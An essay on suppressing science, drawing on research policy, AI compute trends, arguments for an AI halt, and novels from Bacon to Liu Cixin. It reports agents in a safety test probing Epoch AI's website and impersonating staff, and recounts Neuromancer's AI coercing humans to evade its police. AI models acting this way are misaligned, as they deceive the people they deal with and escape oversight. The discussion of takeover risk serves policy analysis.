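# Can scientific progress be stopped? Suppressed science in fiction, in history and in AI policy

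## What does it mean to stop research in a field?

Stopping a line of research means keeping people from learning something they could otherwise have learned. Governments, churches, companies and scientists have all tried to do it. Novelists have imagined it on a larger scale. In Liu Cixin's novels, proton-sized alien computers called sophons falsify the results of physics experiments on Earth. The subject has become a practical one with artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and campaigners want a halt, meaning an enforced stop to work that would make the most capable AI systems more capable. Others ask for a slowdown, meaning an enforced limit that lets AI progress continue at a slower pace.

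To prevent a discovery that capable people would probably make within ten years, someone would have to identify everyone in a position to make it, take away something they all need, and keep it from them and their successors for as long as the discovery remains possible. The effort could fail if it missed a single laboratory.

National statisticians use the definition of research in the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a handbook from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It defines research and development as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of it. To count, the work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and able to yield results that others can reproduce. The uncertainty makes a ban harder to enforce. Nobody can order a laboratory not to find something when neither side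 knows what it is or which experiment leads to it, so the order has to cover a whole kind of activity, including harmless work. Enforcement is easier because the work must be systematic, and planned and budgeted work leaves records of who paid and for what. The OECD also excludes copying and reverse engineering because they produce nothing new, so a ban on research in this strict sense would do nothing to keep a second country from catching up with the first by those means.

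### Finding, publishing, building, using

Suppose a cook is working on a new sauce. If her landlord locks the kitchen, he stops her from finding the recipe. If she has already found it and her employer makes her keep it in a safe, the employer stops publication. If a health inspector refuses to license the bottling plant, the inspector stops the product from being made, even if everyone knows the recipe. If the sauce is already in the shops but a school keeps it out of its canteen, the school stops one use of it.

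These measures differ in what they leave behind. A ban on use leaves the object in existence. A ban on building leaves the design, which anyone beyond the reach of inspectors can still use. Secrecy leaves the knowledge with at least one person and doesn't prevent someone else from discovering the same thing independently. Stopping research before the discovery leaves nothing to guard, but of the four measures, it is the one whose supporters know the least about what they are giving up.

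In practice, the stages of research overlap. The OECD distinguishes three types: basic research, which has no particular use in view; applied research; and experimental development, which produces new products or processes. It adds that they do not necessarily happen in that order. Engineers often learn things while building that contribute to basic science. Closing a university department but leaving the factory open may therefore not prevent a discovery, because the factory's engineers could still make it.

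### Delay, a lasting stop, and loss

Stopping research in a field can mean delaying it or ending it for good. A moratorium, an agreed and usually temporary stop to a kind of research, is normally meant to delay the work. A stop is permanent only if everyone who later has the power to lift it keeps it in place, so nobody living through one can tell it from a long delay.

A delay can be worth having for its own sake. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how fast to scale up a risky technology, gives two reasons: waiting lets people learn whether the technology is dangerous, and it gives them time to reduce the harm. In the paper's model of the second reason, a bad technology turns into a good one at a rate λ(*l*, *t*), where *l* is the technology's scale and *t* is time. λ never rises as *l* grows, so harms are no easier to repair, and may be harder, once the technology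 is everywhere. How much a delay is worth then depends on whether anyone uses the time to repair the harms, and the formula assumes someone does.

The third outcome is the loss of knowledge that people already hold, as when the cook dies without having written the recipe down. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this could happen even to the atomic bomb. Their case rests on tacit knowledge, the kind that people carry as skill and cannot put into words. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on the same research, compared it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb.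 Soviet designers set out to copy it and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. (Not all of that was missing skill. They also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had wrecked.)

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, written for a CIA journal in 2013, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis argued more modestly that a weapons programme without the right know-how will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. He also pointed out that equipment can come to replace skill. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. So a field mainly risks losing skills that people have not yet written down or built into an instrument, and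 even that loss only delays anyone determined to start again.

### What research needs

An enforcer cannot control thoughts directly, so every method of control acts on one or more of the things researchers depend on: people, instruments, materials, money, and communication with one another. Dennis's list of requirements for a nuclear weapon includes physicists and chemists, enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money, institutions able to manage large construction projects, and a test site.

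Governments can control researchers without arresting them. After the Cold War, Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how to bring about a halt, includes the idea of steering AI experts away from dangerous work in a similar way. A government that funds research can also easily stop it by restricting the money, but it can stop more than it intended. New Humanist's *Should research ever be banned?* describes the Dickey Amendment, a 1996 clause in a US spending bill that forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to use injury-prevention funds to promote gun control. The agency read the clause as banning all research into gun violence, and about twenty years of work went undone before Congress clarified the law in 2018.

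Scientists communicate in person as well as through journals. In the 1930s the Berkeley group that invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers on it, yet groups elsewhere often failed to build one until they hired someone from Berkeley. Censoring the papers would have done less to stop the knowledge from spreading than keeping people from changing jobs.

Research is easier to stop in fields that depend on things an enforcer can restrict. A mathematician needs little beyond time, paper and colleagues, while a bomb programme needs factories and rare metals, which are expensive and hard to hide. AI research shares features of both.

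### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. The weights are set during training, the computation that produces the model, rather than written by hand. The network produces a prediction about an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times.

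The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the resulting model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window and web access, and release it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

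Inference means running a finished model to get answers or work from it. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more computation for those steps. A rule that restricted only training would still allow this kind of improvement.

Compute means the amount of computation used, or the chips that supply it. It is measured in FLOP, with one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and training runs are compared by their total FLOP. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, training Grok 4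 would take one chip about 16,000 years, or 100,000 chips about two months. Real runs take longer because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Chips vary in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones.

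So far this resembles the bomb programme, with its large and countable equipment. Algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, is more like mathematics. If a new method halves the compute that a given result requires, every existing chip can do the work of two. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the required compute falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The range matters more than the central guess. In two years, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ FLOP at the central guess, 2.5 × 10²⁵ at the slow end and 4 × 10²² at the fast end. Published estimates vary even more widely, partly because companies rarely disclose their training compute. The term "algorithmic progress" may also mislead, since much of the gain probably comes from better training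 data, and some methods give their full benefit only in very large runs.

An open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones, and its *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. Once people have downloaded the weights, no authority can recall every copy.

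In AI, finding means working out a better training method or learning what a model can do, building means a training run, and using means inference. Publishing can mean releasing a paper, but it can also mean releasing the model's weights, which gives others the working product along with the knowledge. Finding and building are unusually hard to separate in AI, because developers discover much of what a model can do only after they have trained it. In their draft treaty for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They propose limits on the size of training runs together with separate restrictions on research. The reason, according to the short *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),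 where the drafters work, is that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the amount of computing that a dangerous model would require.

### Why some people want a halt and others do not

As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability. AI models solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Models also act as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer by themselves. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident in which agents undergoing another organisation's safety test probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. But when Epoch AI gave six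 models, including the two leaders, real tasks from its own work, none met its standard for employees.

People who want a halt worry most about losing control of AI. Scher and colleagues argue that because training sets a model's weights automatically, nobody can reliably give it chosen goals or check which goals it has acquired. A superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, could then permanently disempower humanity, either deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing something else. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates are expert opinions about an unprecedented event, so they can't be read like an accident rate. Other dangers could arise even if people keep control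 of AI. Criminals or terrorists could use it for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A state that expects a rival's AI to cancel out its nuclear deterrent might strike first, and a government with automated surveillance and policing could hold power with very few people's help. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive these other dangers, and they base their case for a halt chiefly on the risk of losing control.

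Opponents dispute the danger, the remedy, or both. Some expect developers to solve the control problem as they go along, or think that progress may level off first. Bengio and colleagues, who recommend no policy, said in February 2026 that a plateau before 2030 was plausible, though models have kept improving since. They also point out that a halt would limit benefits already arriving in healthcare, education and science, and warn that governments acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, could leak secrets through inspections, and would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the race towards superintelligence is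 worse. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an extra year of delay might reduce the total risk to humanity, but that a delay of centuries would probably be unwise because other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology, could arrive in the meantime.

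## How do stories imagine science being stopped?

Novelists have imagined ways to stop or hide science for four centuries, from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* in the 1620s to Liu Cixin's *Death's End* in 2010. An author decides how a plot turns out, so a ban that collapses in a novel is weak evidence about real bans. But the plot usually has to show somebody enforcing the ban, so readers can easily see what enforcement would take.

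Most of the other stories discussed here appeared between 1939 and 1984, many of them under the threat of the atomic bomb. The Johns Hopkins Magazine's *An End to History* (1977) traces their mood to American scientists after the Second World War, who had gained money and prestige but faced secrecy rules, loyalty checks and government direction. Fiction could express doubts that the leaders of science kept out of their articles on public policy. Jancovich's *‘Chained to the pendulum of our own mad clockwork’* links the same secrecy to a wave of stories about "new dark ages", set in future societies that have turned against science.

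### Falsified instruments

In *The Three-Body Problem* (2008), the first novel of Liu's trilogy, an astrophysicist named Ye Wenjie invites an alien civilisation to Earth. The aliens live on Trisolaris, a planet whose three suns make its climate swing unpredictably between mild and lethal, and they send a fleet to take Earth. The voyage will last about 450 years. According to LitCharts' study guide to the novel, their ruler has learned from Earth's history that human technology is progressing very quickly, so humans could be far behind when the fleet leaves and ahead of it when it arrives. He decides that human science has to stop completely.

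To build each sophon, his scientists use an enormous particle accelerator to unfold a single proton into a flat sheet big enough to wrap around Trisolaris. In the novels, a proton has extra dimensions curled up inside it. They etch computer circuits onto the sheet and fold it back to the size of a proton. An earlier attempt produces a giant mirror that focuses sunlight on the planet and nearly destroys it. In the attempt that works, the sheet blocks out the suns and causes intense cold. The aliens make four sophons, send two to Earth and keep two at home. The sophons on Earth can communicate instantly with the two at home, so Trisolaris doesn't have to wait four years for a signal.

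On Earth, the sophons go first to the most powerful accelerators. An accelerator drives particles together at nearly the speed of light, and detectors record the fragments. Rival theories about the deepest structure of matter tend to predict the same measurements at lower energies, so physicists need very violent collisions to tell them apart. A sophon flies into the path of the particles and produces false debris. If a collision breaks it up, LitCharts notes, the pieces become more sophons, which can move on to other machines. Sophons travel so fast that very few can cover every accelerator on the planet.

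The false results don't have to be convincing. Ding Yi, a physicist in the novel, explains the problem by asking Wang Miao, a nanomaterials researcher, to play the same easy billiard shot in several parts of the room and then imagine that the ball behaved differently each time. In the newest accelerators, physicists repeat a collision under identical conditions and get a different result. If the sophons had produced consistent false results, physicists might have built a wrong theory on them and later found the mistake. Random results give them no regularity to build on, and some physicists conclude that nature has no laws. The sophons prevent physicists from getting results that others can reproduce, which the OECD's definition of research requires.

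Engineers can carry on because they mostly use laws that physicists established long ago. They can also test an engine by running it, without needing an accelerator. To stop them, the sophons would have to interfere with every test in every workshop, and a handful of proton-sized objects cannot do that. In the second novel, *The Dark Forest* (2008), humans spend two centuries improving what they already understand. They build a large war fleet and grow confident that they will win. Then a single Trisolaran probe destroys the fleet by ramming the ships. The probe's shell is held together by the strong interaction, the force that binds the nuclei of atoms, and no human weapon can damage it. Humans could not have made such a material without the physics that the sophons had kept from them.

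Over two centuries, though, engineers might still make something that threatens the invasion, so the aliens also rely on surveillance. A Chinese general calls the sophons "omnipresent eyes" because people can no longer do anything without Trisolaris knowing. The aliens also pass instructions to the Earth-Trisolaris Organization, a secret society of human supporters whose members can threaten or kill people, which the sophons, being protons, cannot do.

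The sophons also frighten researchers. They can put letters and numbers on developing photographs or directly on a person's retina, and Wang Miao begins to see a countdown wherever he looks. According to LitCharts, he visits the physicist Shen Yufei, who tells him, correctly, that the countdown will end if he stops his nanomaterials research. That research needs no accelerator, so the aliens have to target him instead. Frightening one person can be enough to close a whole project. Several leading scientists kill themselves when their experiments stop making sense.

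The pressure on Wang fails, and an international force uses his ultra-strong filaments to slice apart the ship that holds the organisation's messages from Trisolaris. Governments learn about the sophons from those messages.

The sophons cannot read minds, so the United Nations gives four people, called Wallfacers, almost unlimited resources to carry out plans that they explain to nobody. Human agents of Trisolaris work out three of the plans. The fourth Wallfacer, a sociologist named Luo Ji, finds a threat that requires no new physics. He believes that the galaxy is full of civilisations that destroy any other whose location they learn, and he prepares to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, which would also give away Earth's and expose both worlds to destruction. In response, the aliens divert their fleet and agree to help human science, ending a block on physics that no physicist had found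 a way around.

Liu does not present the aliens as just, but he never suggests they are wrong to fear human progress. Proposals to control AI chips also target an instrument that researchers need, but they would withhold it rather than corrupt it.

### Licences and funding

In Isaac Asimov's "The Dead Past" (1956), a government office censors research by turning down applications. The government directs all research and forbids scholars to work outside their narrow speciality. Arnold Potterley, a historian of ancient Carthage, wants to know whether the Carthaginians really burned children as sacrifices. A machine called the chronoscope can show the past, but the government controls it, and an official named Thaddeus Araman refuses to let Potterley use it.

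Potterley persuades a young physicist, Jonas Foster, to build a chronoscope in secret. Foster's uncle, Ralph Nimmo, helps them. He is a science writer and, like all science writers in the story, has a government licence. They discover that the government has been suppressing chronoscope research. Foster still invents a version much smaller than the original, which uses much less power. He also proves that no chronoscope can see back further than about 120 years, because random noise drowns out the signal. The government must therefore have made up the reports it published of what it saw in earlier centuries.

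Potterley then turns against the project. He and his wife lost their baby daughter in a house fire years before, and he realises that his wife would spend the rest of her life watching the child through the machine. He reports the project to the authorities and takes the blame. But Foster, who has come to see himself as a champion of free inquiry, tries to publish, and Araman arrests him.

Araman then explains that the censors have been afraid of the end of privacy. The past includes what happened a hundredth of a second ago, so anyone with a chronoscope can watch anyone else at any moment, in any room. Araman caught the conspirators by spying on them with the government's own machine, and he admits that some of his staff break the rules and use it to watch people for private reasons. His explanation comes too late, because Nimmo, hoping to draw the blame away from his nephew, has already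 sent the plans to several of his usual publicity outlets. Araman wishes a "happy goldfish bowl to you, to me, to everyone" and drops the arrests.

Asimov wrote in his autobiography that he had wanted to reverse the usual assumption that government planning is tyrannical and free inquiry is good. The censors in the story are right about the danger. Their method works for years because it looks like ordinary bureaucracy, in which officials can refuse an application with little explanation. Araman could not safely have given the real reason, since a public warning that the machine can spy on anybody would have told people why they might want to build it. But because the reason is secret, Foster and Nimmo assume that the censors are merely tyrants, and they act on that assumption. Araman can look at any event of the last century, but he misses Nimmo's letters because nobody thought to watch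 Nimmo.

Once the plans are out, he cannot recall them. The Johns Hopkins Magazine article opens with another sentence of Asimov's, about how it is impossible to put "the mushroom cloud back into that nice shiny uranium sphere".

In Asimov's "Trends" (1939), a popular movement takes over the government and uses it to control research. John Harman plans to fly a rocket to the Moon in 1973. A newspaper calls him a blasphemer, and an evangelist named Otis Eldredge leads a crowd to the launch site. One of Harman's colleagues, a follower of Eldredge, has sabotaged the rocket, which explodes and kills 28 people. Within a week Congress makes rocket experiments a capital crime. Eldredge's followers later win control of Congress and set up a bureau to supervise all scientific research. In March 1978 the bureau bans all independent research.

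Harman meanwhile hides on a farm in Minnesota and builds a second rocket with the rest of his fortune and a few engineers he trusts. A month after the bureau's edict, he flies around the Moon and lands across the river from Washington. By then Eldredge has died and people are tired of the bureau, so they greet Harman as a hero and turn against the movement.

The idea came to Asimov while he was doing research for an academic's book on resistance to new technology. He gives the suppressors no good argument. Their power depends on public anger and fades with it. Their law threatens execution, but they can't enforce it against people like Harman without finding them first.

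### Taboo and religion

Frank Herbert set *Dune* (1965) ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a crusade in which humans destroyed all computers and intelligent machines. The crusade left a commandment, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." It bans building such machines across an interstellar empire, which has too many worlds for any inspectorate to search. Herbert's characters mostly obey because they grew up thinking of these machines as an abomination and expect their neighbours to think so too.

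A society that travels between the stars still has calculations to do, so it trains people to do them. Mentats are human computers who memorise and analyse huge amounts of information for the noble families that employ them. The navigators of the Spacing Guild guide ships between stars by foreseeing a safe path. The Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood, train their members in extraordinary control of mind and body. Because the ban stops families from building navigation computers, they depend on the Guild's navigators, who can see ahead only by taking large amounts of spice, a drug that comes from a single desert planet. Herbert uses this dependence in the plot. The hero, Paul Atreides, takes the imperial throne by threatening to cut off the supply of spice, which would stop all travel between the stars.

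Herbert gives only a brief reason for the crusade. An old woman of the Bene Gesserit tells Paul that people once handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, and that this let other people with machines enslave them. In the prequels by his son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, the oppressor is a computer network called Omnius, which rules most of humanity for 900 years before the revolt. This is a much plainer justification for the ban than Herbert's. In his own books, the taboo has kept out artificial minds, but emperors and hereditary nobles rule the people who live under it, so they are hardly free.

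The taboo weakens gradually in Herbert's later novels. Engineers on the planet Ix sell devices that come closer and closer to what the commandment forbids, and customers keep buying them even though they disapprove of Ix. Some of these devices can replace the navigators.

Walter M. Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959) begins about six hundred years after a nuclear war. The survivors of the war blamed the people who had made the weapons possible. Mobs killed scientists, then teachers, and in the end almost anyone who could read, and they burned the books. Miller calls this the Simplification. Enough angry people in every town could carry it out without a government or technical skill. An engineer named Leibowitz joined the Church and founded an order of monks to smuggle books to safety or memorize them. A mob killed him, but the order survived.

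The monks copy scientific papers for centuries without understanding them. One of them spends years making a decorated copy of a circuit diagram, with gold leaf and vines. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge applies here, because the documents survive but everyone who knew how to use them is dead. Scholars eventually work out what the documents mean, but it takes many generations. Gunn points out in *Libraries in Science Fiction* that the library gives people the information they need to rebuild a technical civilisation, and that this civilisation again destroys itself with nuclear weapons.

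The mobs were therefore right about where the knowledge would lead. Miller still shows them as murderers and treats the monks who defeated them with affection. Clifford Simak's story "Aesop" (1947) is similarly gloomy. In it, a robot laments that "a man will invent a bow and arrow, no matter what you do".

In other stories of the period, politics rather than religion stops science. Jancovich describes Andre Norton's *The Stars Are Ours* (1954), in which governments value science only for its use in war and restrict researchers with security rules. Some scientists form international teams and sell their services to governments and companies, regardless of nationality or belief. Their employers come to hate and fear them, nationalists destroy the movement, and a dark age follows without a nuclear war. In the film *Planet of the Apes* (1968), the apes strictly control what their scientists may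 investigate. The apes live among the remains of a human civilisation that blew itself up, which an honest archaeologist could discover.

### Police

Larry Niven's Known Space stories, which he began in 1964, have the most complete research police in this group. The United Nations governs Earth and regulates all scientific research. Its police force, the ARM, suppresses any technology that might lead to a dangerous weapon, enforces limits on childbearing, and hunts criminals who steal human organs for transplant. Because almost any powerful invention could serve as a weapon, the ARM has to suspect nearly everything, so it recruits suspicious people. By the twenty-fifth century it induces paranoid schizophrenia in its agents to make them better at the job.

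Earth gets peace but makes fewer scientific breakthroughs than expected from a planet of some 18 billion people. The authorities diagnose anyone who can even imagine building a weapon as mentally ill and prescribe drugs. Then the Kzinti, a warlike species resembling large cats, attack. Humans have no weapons left, but they hold off the first assaults partly with giant lasers on Mercury, built to send power to distant colonies. The faster-than-light drive that helps them win comes from another alien species, and a fleet from a human colony is the first to use it in the war.

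The ARM's authority covers only Earth and the Moon, where it succeeds for centuries. But it cannot stop aliens from developing weapons, and it leaves the people it protects unable to fight back. Niven leaves readers free to conclude either that the ARM prevented several wars on Earth or that it almost lost the more important war against the aliens.

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the police have a narrower job. Artificial intelligences are legal, but the Turing Registry tracks them, and its agents must prevent any of them from becoming more intelligent. Every AI is fitted with a device that can destroy it at once if it tries. The agents can also arrest people in other jurisdictions under treaty. They need to know of every AI and notice in time when one starts to improve itself, which is close to what a ban on research into better AI methods would require.

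A wealthy family has built two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, and has given Wintermute a drive to merge with the other. The legal restrictions prevent Wintermute from doing this alone, so it recruits humans. It rebuilds the personality of a broken former soldier and uses him to hire a hacker named Case and a mercenary named Molly. Case's employer has planted slow-acting poison in his blood and will remove it only if he finishes the job. Turing agents find and arrest Case, and one of them accuses him of caring nothing for his own species. Wintermute kills them with machines it has taken over. The team breaks through Neuromancer's defences with a Chinese military virus and forces a member of the family to speak the password, which allows the two AIs to merge.

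The police had watched the AIs but had given too little attention to the people an AI might pay, deceive or threaten. Gibson doesn't settle whether the police were right. The merged intelligence spreads through the world's computer network, tells Case it has found a signal from another star, and otherwise leaves him alone.

Robert Heinlein put a world police force at the centre of "Solution Unsatisfactory", published in May 1941, before the Manhattan Project had built anything. In the story, scientists invent a radioactive dust that kills everyone it reaches. There is no defence against it, so any country that makes some can destroy any other. Jancovich reports that Heinlein drew the idea from conversations with Robert Cornog and other scientists, some of whom later worked on the real bomb. Heinlein works through the consequences until one authority holds all the dust and rules the world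 as a dictatorship. He did not want this outcome, as his title makes clear, but he could not find a better one in a world with such a weapon.

In Liu's *Death's End*, the last novel of the sophon trilogy, humans impose a ban on themselves. They have learned that hostile civilisations may attack the Solar System at any time. Ships that travel at the speed of light would let a few people escape while everyone else stayed to die, and the public finds this so unfair that governments outlaw the research. Thomas Wade, a former intelligence chief, continues it illegally and makes a basic engine. As he had promised, he asks the engineer Cheng Xin for permission to go on. She refuses, and the authorities execute him.

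The attack comes some decades later and collapses the Solar System into two dimensions. Only something moving at the speed of light can escape. One ship has an engine from Wade's experiments, and Cheng Xin and her assistant escape in it while almost everyone else in the Solar System dies. The authorities had enforced their ban effectively. They were right that escape would be unfair, but they had not considered what would happen if it became the only way for anyone to survive.

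### Concealment by scientists

In Bacon's *New Atlantis*, scientists work freely and decide for themselves what the rest of the world may know. European sailors land on an unknown island called Bensalem, where one of the heads of a research institute, Salomon's House, tells them about its deep caves, high towers, gardens, furnaces, new poisons and medicines, and cannons stronger than any in Europe. According to the Project Gutenberg text, the fellows meet to decide which discoveries to publish, and they all take an oath to conceal the rest. They reveal some of these secrets to the state, "and some not".

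Concealment here blocks publication without slowing research. Twelve of the institute's fellows even sail abroad under false nationalities to bring back books and experiments from other countries. Bensalem hides its existence from those countries, so no rivals know what to look for. The institute also has few fellows to keep quiet. Bacon's list of their duties adds up to 36 people, although he also mentions apprentices and many servants.

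Bacon clearly approves of the secrecy. The head of the institute travels in a jewelled chariot, and the crowd stands in perfect order to see him pass. Nobody in the story breaks the oath, disputes a decision to keep something secret, or asks what right the fellows have to withhold discoveries from their own government. Bacon left the book unfinished, and the secrecy is still intact where the text ends.

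Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Physicists* (1962) gives the same duty to one man, Johann Wilhelm Möbius, whose discoveries could hand any government unlimited power. He leaves his family, claims that King Solomon appears to him, and enters a private asylum, where he expects that nobody will take his work seriously. Two other patients, who call themselves Newton and Einstein, are sane physicists working for rival intelligence services, and each has orders to bring Möbius back to his own side. Each of the three men has murdered a nurse to protect his secret.

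Möbius tells the agents that he has burned his manuscripts. He argues that any of them who leaves will end up working for a state that will use his knowledge to kill, and that a physicist can now be free only in a madhouse. They agree to stay for life. Then the head of the asylum, Mathilde von Zahnd, tells them that she has been copying the manuscripts for years and has built a business empire on the discoveries, which she means to use to rule the world. She also believes that Solomon speaks to her, so the only insane person among them is the one who has the knowledge. The three physicists are now her prisoners, and because of the murders, nobody outside will believe them.

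Möbius had judged the danger correctly, but his plan depended on nobody reading his papers in the years before he burned them, and he had put them within reach of the person who controlled the building. Dürrenmatt wrote in his notes to the play that what concerns everyone can be solved only by everyone, and that an individual who tries to solve it alone must fail.

Scientists in fiction who refuse openly are no safer. In Simak's *The Cosmic Engineers* (1939), as Jancovich recounts, Caroline Martin refuses to give her government a discovery that would win a war and, she believes, wreck the Solar System. Her superiors call her a traitor, strip the engines from an old warship, and leave her drifting in it beyond the planets for a thousand years. She succeeds in keeping the weapon unused because, unlike Möbius, she left nothing for them to copy.

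### The methods side by side

The last column of the table shows whether the author treats the suppressors' fear as justified, not whether they deserve to win.

| Method | Story | Power the enforcer needs | Point of failure | Were the suppressors right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified instruments | *The Three-Body Problem* and *The Dark Forest* | Access to every accelerator, constant surveillance, human helpers | It cannot read minds, and Luo Ji finds a threat that needs no new physics | Right that humans could overtake them; they are still invaders |
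| Licences and funding | "The Dead Past" | Control of research careers and of the only known machine | A cheaper design, and a writer whom nobody was watching | Yes, about the danger |
| Licences and criminal law | "Trends" | A majority in Congress and lasting public anger | A hidden private project succeeds and opinion turns | No |
| Taboo | *Dune* and its sequels | A shared belief on every inhabited world, and people who can replace the machines | Useful devices that come ever closer to the forbidden kind | Herbert leaves it open; the prequels say yes |
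| Mob violence | *A Canticle for Leibowitz* | Enough angry people everywhere to kill the learned and burn their books | Monks preserve copies | Right about the danger, but murderers |
| Research police | Niven's ARM stories | Power to inspect and suppress all research on Earth | Aliens outside its jurisdiction | Partly |
| AI police | *Neuromancer* | A register of every AI, a means of destroying each one, powers of arrest across borders | An AI recruits human accomplices | Gibson leaves it open |
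| World dictatorship | "Solution Unsatisfactory" | Sole possession of the deadliest weapon | Nobody can restrain the dictator | Perhaps the best of several bad choices |
| Legal ban | *Death's End* | Public support and the will to execute offenders | It holds until nearly everyone needs the banned engine | No |
| Collective secrecy | *New Atlantis* | A small group that keeps its oath, on an island nobody knows | None shown | Yes |
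| One scientist's secrecy | *The Physicists* | Sole possession of the discovery | Von Zahnd copies the papers | Yes, about the danger |
| Open refusal | *The Cosmic Engineers* | A discovery that exists only in one person's head, and the courage to accept punishment | None shown; the government never gets the weapon | Yes, by her own account |

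## Can fiction tell us whether a halt would work?

Of the twelve schemes in the table above, ten break down, wear away, or end in disaster or tyranny. Only Bacon's oath of secrecy and Caroline Martin's refusal work as intended. Novelists would probably write much the same stories even if somebody could stop science for long, because a novel about an office that quietly turned down dangerous applications for three centuries would have almost no plot. The failures in the table are therefore little evidence that a real halt would fail.

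Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose real bans usually fail, and nine in ten stories about bans show them failing. If writers need the failure for the drama, about nine in ten stories would show it even if real bans usually held. The two probabilities are about equal, so the stories should not change anyone's opinion about whether real bans work.

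### The case against stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had noticed that people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when he mentioned advanced AI. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be more likely than a war in which heroes beat an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch.

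Yudkowsky thinks that correcting for the taste for drama would not be enough, because a story cannot express uncertainty. A novelist has to pick one possibility, even where a forecaster could say "I don't know". Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a sword of pure titanium with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability and a shimmering black discus with 45%.

He also objects to starting a discussion from a fictional scenario. When a question has a huge number of possible answers, most of the evidence is needed just to find the few that deserve attention. He calls a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* a 100-bit proposition. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 98 bits to get from 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities down to four, and only two more to settle on one. Someone who opens a debate on AI policy by asking whether Gibson's Turing police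 would succeed has skipped nearly all of that narrowing.

A film can mislead people who know it is fiction. Yudkowsky points out that nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Yet people will object to a proposal by saying "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as though the war had really happened. The film comes to mind easily, and people tend to judge things that come to mind easily as more likely.

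### What a writer can find out

Wei Dai, in *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010), replied that fiction can supply insight even where it supplies little evidence. A perfect reasoner would have no use for insight because it would already have considered every hypothesis, but people overlook some. A civil servant designing a register of AI systems might never have considered an AI that hires people to get round the rules, as Wintermute does in *Neuromancer*. Having read the novel, she can check whether her register would catch such an AI, though she has learned nothing about how likely one is. One reader of Dai's essay objected that in a sane world, people would get such ideas from serious study of the future and not from entertainers. That seems right, but it is a reason to do more of that study, and the same idea is just as useful when it comes from a novel.

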